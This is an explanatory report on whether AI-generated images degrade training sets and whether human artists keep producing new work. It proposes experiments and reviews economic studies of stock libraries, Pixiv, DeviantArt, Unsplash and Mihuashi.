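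An ablation could test the assertions by measuring how a generator's performance changes with the share of generated images in its training set. Researchers would start with 100 million photographs from before 2022, replace 0%, 1%, 3%, 10% or 30% of them with generated images collected from the web, and train the same medium-sized generator on each set. Replacing photographs, rather than adding to them, would give every model the same amount of data. They would need several runs for each set, because differences as small as the one in Diff-Aid could be due to chance.

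Developers should test the models twice, once after pre-training and again after fine-tuning them on the same good photographs. Meituan's team claims that contamination speeds up early learning and that the harm appears later, so a single early test could make generated images look beneficial. The tests should measure realism and variety, and should assess rare subjects separately from common ones.

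The curve would describe contamination, but not filters, which also remove human work. That requires a second comparison, on a recent crawl, with four versions of the same collection:

1. unfiltered
2. filtered by a detector
3. with as many images removed at random as the detector removed
4. with the most contaminated sources removed

A developer needs the third version to tell whether a detector cleans a collection or only makes it smaller, because that version shows how much of any change comes from having less data.

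Developers may be able to supply some of the missing details without training new models. Meituan's team could publish the fraction of generated images it tested and the resulting scores. Tencent could publish its cutoff for dropping a source, and MOSI.AI could publish the number of images its detector flagged in ReLAION.

The results would matter to sellers as well as developers. If harm begins when 1% of a training set is generated, a developer should avoid any source that is more than 9% generated, even with a good detector, and photographers on Adobe Stock will have little chance of getting their work into training sets other than Adobe's. If harm begins only above 10%, a developer can filter Adobe Stock and keep nearly all of the photographers' work.

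## Whether people keep supplying new work

A developer who could filter out every AI-generated item would still depend on people for new photographs, drawings and books. Economists have studied whether generated images crowded out human work on sites where those images arrived suddenly, and have also studied artists who found their own work in a training set. People uploaded less in nearly every case. It is harder to tell whether they also made less, and the effect on later models is even more uncertain.

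### Tennis balls and Starbucks

Goldberg and Lam don't name the stock library they studied, but their description fits Adobe Stock. The library pays contributors 33%, announced in December 2022 that it would accept labelled generated images, and develops its own image generator. It admitted generated images in some markets and did not accept them as "editorial" pictures, which show real brands or illustrate the news, because of copyright concerns.

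Goldberg and Lam used this split to make a before-and-after comparison with a control group. They collected 3.28 million images by 62,124 artists under 1,841 narrow search keywords. Of these keywords, 395 were brands, such as Starbucks and Chanel, for which contributors couldn't sell generated pictures. The rest were subjects, such as "tennis ball", for which they could.

Comparing uploads before and after the change would not be enough, because uploads might have risen or fallen anyway. A *difference-in-differences* comparison uses the control group to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Suppose monthly uploads under "tennis ball" rise from 100 to 180 while those under "Starbucks" fall from 100 to 90. (The figures are invented.) Without the new policy, tennis ball uploads would presumably have fallen to 90 as well, so the policy doubled them. In general,

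effect = (after / before, open markets) / (after / before, closed markets) − 1.

The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel paths without the policy. Goldberg and Lam found that the groups had followed parallel paths before the policy. They have since revised their estimates, and the latest are in the abstract of a talk Goldberg gave at the Ryan Institute in May 2026.

| Change in markets open to generated images | May 2025 | May 2026 |
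|---|---|---|
| New images, all | +119% | +136% |
| New images, not generated | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists, all | +89% | +47% |
| Active artists, non-AI | −22% | −29% |
| Sales, all | +48% | +82% |
| Sales, images not generated | −32% | −28% |

(The 2025 column converts the paper's logarithms into percentages. Its introduction skips this step for several figures and gives the rise in sales as 39%.)

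The abstract doesn't explain the revisions, some of which are large. The estimated growth in active artists nearly halved, and the estimated growth in sales rose by more than two thirds. But all six effects stayed in the same direction, and the estimated fall in human-made images stayed between 15% and 20%.

In the 2026 estimates, the number of non-AI artists fell 29%, almost twice as much as their output. Either the remaining artists uploaded about 20% more each, or those who left had uploaded little. Some of the 29% may not have left, because an artist who switched entirely to generated images would also drop out of the count.

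Some artists reacted before they had much competition. Goldberg and Lam treat the policy as starting six months after its announcement, and human output had already fallen by about 14% during those six months.

The design has a few weak points. Image generators became widely available in the same months, and customers could use them to make a picture of a tennis ball but not a genuine news photograph of a Starbucks. Part of the fall in human sales could therefore come from customers who generated pictures instead of licensing them, though Goldberg and Lam think this unlikely. Photographers who gave up on tennis balls might also have switched to shopfronts, which would raise uploads in the control group and exaggerate the effect. The results were largely the same when Goldberg and Lam gave more weight to the control keywords least like the open ones. Undeclared generated images would make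 the effect look smaller, because they count as human work.

### Clusters and niches

To measure variety, Goldberg and Lam converted each image into a list of 1,046 numbers, so that similar pictures have similar lists. In 2025 they reported that generated images had increased variety. By this measure, the spread of each month's new images grew by about 6%, while that of the human-made ones shrank by about 4%. According to the 2026 abstract, generated images cluster heavily in a narrow range of characteristics, which may limit their value, and human artists have moved into niches.

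The two findings on generated images can both be true. If photographs of tennis balls are scattered around one region, and sellers add 500 glossy generated images of tennis balls floating in space, the spread increases because the new group is far from the old one, even though the 500 images contain roughly one new idea. The 2025 paper's plots of a few sample markets showed this pattern, with generated images tightly clustered in previously empty areas.

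A developer who copies the whole market therefore gets hundreds of copies of one new idea, and a model trained on them may learn that tennis balls usually float. A filter for near-duplicates would remove some of the excess. Each human picture adds more variety because it fills a gap that other pictures leave. Losing some human work on a crowded subject also does little harm.

Photographers choose niches where pictures still sell, and these may not be the niches that training sets lack. Ordinary subjects also change, so if photographers stop taking plain pictures of offices, phones and street clothes because generators supply them, later models will have few real examples of how offices looked in 2026 to train on.

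Small markets are the greatest concern. In the 2025 version, generated images grew fastest under the least-used keywords, and Goldberg and Lam found that production in niche markets shifted almost entirely to generated images. Bobbin lace would be one such market. Even if human artists move to less crowded kinds of picture, generated images can still take over small subjects, where a few sellers with generators can outproduce everyone else.

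### Pixiv's illustrators

The study of Pixiv used the same method on a different shock. On 3 October 2022 the company behind NovelAI, a subscription writing service, launched an image generator that specialised in anime- and manga-style art. Kim and colleagues compared illustrators with comic artists. The generator suited single illustrations better than comics, where a character has to look the same in every panel. In November 2022 about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4% of comics.

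Kim and colleagues followed about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted before the launch. Relative to the comic artists, illustrators reduced their uploads by 10.1%, or by 11.3% counting only work made without AI. The fall was larger for illustrators who linked to shops or paid subscriptions (14.3%) than for the others (9.4%). The most productive 1% reduced their uploads the most, by about 15%, while the least productive half uploaded about 7% more.

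Viewers' attention fell further than uploads. Each illustration received about 30% fewer new bookmarks a month than it would have if it had followed the same trend as comics. Artists on Pixiv earn money from viewers by selling subscriptions and commissions, so losing viewers gives them a reason to post less. The drop in bookmarks was greater for fan art of games and series that attracted more generated pictures. Uploads also tended to fall more for those games and series, but the evidence was weaker (*p* = 0.075).

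The most exposed illustrators also changed what they drew. They used tags popular with AI users, such as descriptions of a character's appearance, less often and spread their work over more series. This resembles the move into niches at the stock library, but the change was small. Heavily affected tags fell by about two percentage points, from about 20% of the tags these illustrators used.

Comic artists are an imperfect control group, because viewers tired of generated illustrations may have turned to comics, which would make the illustrators' losses look larger. The data also end in March 2023, six months after the launch, so they cover only the first reaction to an early generator.

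The study's main estimate also leaves out newcomers, who could offset a fall in established artists' output. Its tables show 109,495 new illustrators after the launch who mostly posted their own work, and 23,145 who mostly posted generated pictures. The AI users averaged 15 posts a month and the others three. Multiplying posts by active months gives about 690,000 posts from the AI newcomers and 560,000 from the rest. People were still joining Pixiv to show their own drawings, but the study doesn't show whether they were joining as quickly as before.

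### Artists who object to training

Peukert and his colleagues studied Unsplash's 2020 release of 25,000 images for AI training, which came before generated images were competing with anyone's work. According to Esade, photographers whose pictures were in the release later uploaded about 40% fewer new ones than comparable photographers whose pictures were not, and were more likely to leave the site. The gap widened after August 2022, when public image generators made the purpose of such releases obvious. Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs.

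The effect on the whole collection was much smaller. Over three years, the release reduced the variety of new images by about 4% and increased repetition by 2.5%. The photographers were not asked for their reasons, but those whose pictures were in the release were three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that promises to keep pictures out of AI training.

*Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) examined a similar dispute at DeviantArt, a large art site. On 11 November 2022 the site launched an image generator and made its members' work available as training data by default. It reversed the default after two days, but many artists had already closed their accounts or stopped posting. Lin compared digital artists with makers of jewellery, dolls and woodwork, whom an image generator threatens less. Among artists who didn't use AI, digital artists posted 21% fewer works a month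 than they would have if their posting had followed the same trend as the craft artists'.

Withdrawal can be hard to reverse. Lin cites research by Huang, Fu and Ghose on the Chinese art site LOFTER, where artists published 40% to 50% fewer works after the site introduced an AI generator. They kept publishing less after the site removed the generator.

| Site | What changed | Fall in human work posted |
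|---|---|---|
| Stock library | Generated images admitted | 15% |
| Pixiv | Generator launched elsewhere | 11% |
| DeviantArt | Generator launched, work opted in to training | 21% |
| Unsplash | Own pictures released for training | 40% |

The drops in new work are larger where artists' own work went into training, but the samples also differ. Lin chose artists whose work DeviantArt had featured, and Peukert's team used photographers whose work Unsplash's editors had selected. Kim and colleagues, who covered a whole site, argue that studies of prominent artists overstate the average effect, since the busiest illustrators on Pixiv cut back the most. But the busiest artists also supply the most pictures, so their cutbacks matter more for training data.

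### Evidence of gains

Goldberg and Lam found that the quality of new images rose after the library admitted generated ones. In their 2026 estimates, the rise was 10% overall and 2% among human-made images, and they conclude from the second figure that the weaker human artists left. In the 2025 version, "quality" is the probability that an image will sell, as predicted from the picture by a program trained on sales from before the change, so it reflects what customers bought then.

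Buyers wanted the generated images, but seem to have been close to indifferent between them and human-made ones. Stanford GSB, the business school where Goldberg works, instead describes customers as choosing generated images over human-made ones. The 2026 estimates imply that for every 100 new images the library would otherwise have sold, it sold 182, of which 72 were human-made and 110 generated. For every 100 images that would otherwise have been uploaded, contributors uploaded 85 human-made images and 151 generated ones. A generated image therefore sold about 0.86 times as often as a human-made one (110/151 divided by 72/85).

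Adobe hasn't published the ratio *k*, and this estimate of it is rough because it relies on averages over keywords of different sizes and because the study counts an image as sold if anyone has ever licensed it. If *k* is 0.86 across Adobe Stock, generated images make up about 44% of its sales, close to their share of the catalogue. A developer who trained only on images that had sold would then exclude few of the generated ones.

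The strongest case that artists can gain comes from China. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) uses 197,068 orders from Mihuashi, a site where customers commission pictures from freelance artists. On 6 October 2022, hackers leaked the NovelAI generator, which let people in China who couldn't subscribe to it run it for free. The paper compares orders for full-length anime characters, which the generator drew well, with orders for wallpapers, which it didn't.

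Prices fell by 47%, orders rose by 235% and revenue rose by 76%. The paper reports these changes as 64%, 121% and 56%, but those figures are changes in logarithms, which are close to percentages only when they are small. Read as percentages, they would mean that revenue fell by a fifth, because 0.36 × 2.21 is 0.80. Artists who had registered before the leak won 97% of the completed orders.

The same generator coincided with less posting on Pixiv and more commissions on Mihuashi, where artists talk to customers and revise each picture until it is right. Early generators couldn't do this. Most of the growth in commissions came from cheap orders for personal use, apparently from people who had previously found a commission too expensive.

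The effects are large, but the evidence for them is limited. It comes from comparing one category with another over less than five months, so anything else that made anime characters popular that winter would look like an effect of the leak. Some customers may also have moved from related categories, such as avatars. Newcomers had little time to win work, which could explain much of the 97%.

Nobody knows how the artists made the pictures, which matters for training data. Established artists may have earned more because they used the leaked generator themselves. If so, some of the extra commissions were partly generated. Customers may also keep personal commissions private, so even a drawing made entirely by hand might never reach a crawler.

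Book releases are a second piece of contrary evidence. Reimers and Waldfogel counted between 1.2 and 1.5 million new e-books without AI text each year from 2022 to 2025, although revenue per novel fell in most genres.

### Where the missing work goes

A fall in human artists' uploads has a modest effect on the mix of a training set. In the 2026 estimates for the stock library, 64% of new images are generated (151 of every 236). If human artists had kept uploading 100 images instead of 85, the generated share would have been 60%. The 2025 version also gives a lower, direct figure of 36% for the period after the announcement, and the difference calculated from that figure is also about four points. Nearly all the change in the mix comes from the generated images that sellers added.

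The supply argument therefore depends on what the missing pictures would have shown, and on whether they exist somewhere else.

Some work has probably disappeared. Kneschke's counts in PetaPixel imply that the part of Adobe Stock not declared as AI-generated grew by an average of about 17 million images a year over 20 years, but by no more than about 17 million in total over the two years to April 2025. Its annual net growth therefore fell to about half the long-run average or less, a much steeper fall than 15%. Deletions and stricter moderation may explain part of the fall. A decline across all kinds of photographs may also explain part of it, and a difference-in-differences comparison can't detect such a decline because it cancels out changes common to both groups.

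Other work is still being made but is posted in fewer places. Among 1,467 DeviantArt artists who also posted on Instagram, Lin found that the digital artists posted less on DeviantArt but no less on Instagram. Their DeviantArt posts were as popular as before, so they weren't holding back only their best pieces. Lin concludes that they were still making as much art. The Unsplash photographers didn't change their Instagram activity either.

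The conclusion depends on Instagram posts reflecting what an artist makes. A photographer who posts a weekly highlight there could take half as many pictures and still have one to post each week. The conclusion also offers little reassurance to most developers, because Meta, which owns Instagram, can easily collect pictures posted only there, while other companies' crawlers can't.

Photographers are also taking down work that was already public. PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* reports a January 2026 survey by the Association of Photographers, a British trade body. Members had an average of 9,000 images on their own websites, down from 14,000 a year earlier, which the association attributes to worries about AI training. PhotoWorkout calls this a 46% drop, but the averages give 36%. Members who answer such a survey are likely to feel strongly about AI, and the two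 averages may come from different groups of members.

Older crawls will still contain many of the deleted pictures, so developers who kept those crawls lose little. Developers who start collecting now will miss the deleted pictures, and all developers will miss the pictures that photographers never put online.

Some of the withheld work might return if its makers were paid. *The Silent Collapse*, by the picture agency trade body CEPIC, puts Shutterstock's income from licensing content for AI at $104 million a year and cites a projection of $250 million by 2027. Individual photographers are less willing, and 90% in the British survey refused to license their work for AI. But according to cizucu (2026), a photography site that reported the same survey, over 98% wanted payment for past unauthorised use and more than 85% thought developers should need prior consent. These photographers may object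 more to the terms on offer than to licensing itself.

A licence also doesn't guarantee that developers can use the work. Unsplash+ pays photographers and keeps their pictures out of training, so developers lose the pictures that move there. Photographers' work can also drop out of training sets even if they change nothing, because a developer may remove the whole site where they sell.

The effect on training data depends largely on whether the 15% drop in human output is a one-time fall or the first of several. With 85 new photographs of a subject instead of 100, the typical random error in what a model learns about it rises by about 8%, which most developers could tolerate. If human output fell by 15% every year, only a fifth would remain after ten years. The data behind the 2025 version of the stock study cover 32 months, which is too short to show whether the drop will repeat.

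### Counting what people make

Every study above counts uploads to a site rather than the pictures people made. Researchers could count the pictures by recruiting 2,000 photographers and illustrators who were active in 2021 and asking them every three months how many pictures they had finished, put on open websites, placed with a library, and shown to nobody. Cameras and drawing programs date their files, so participants wouldn't have to rely on memory. The panel would need several hundred newcomers each year, since established artists retire or change careers even without competition from AI.

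Stock libraries could supply the long series that the economists lack. Adobe knows when each contributor joined and each file arrived, so it could publish monthly counts of uploads and deletions of files not declared as AI-generated, grouped by the year the contributor joined. These counts would distinguish between people leaving, people slowing down, and fewer people starting, which the net total combines.

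Researchers could also measure how much new work is available for training. They could list 10,000 subjects, from handshakes to bobbin lace, and count each year how many gained at least 100 new photographs whose makers could show the original files. They would make separate counts for pictures on the open web and pictures that a developer could license. If the open-web count fell and the licensable count held steady, developers could get new work by paying for it. If both fell while the panel went on making as many pictures as before, the obstacle would be photographers' consent, which better terms might secure. If the panel was making fewer pictures, higher fees might still bring photographers back, but nobody could later take the pictures missed in the meantime.
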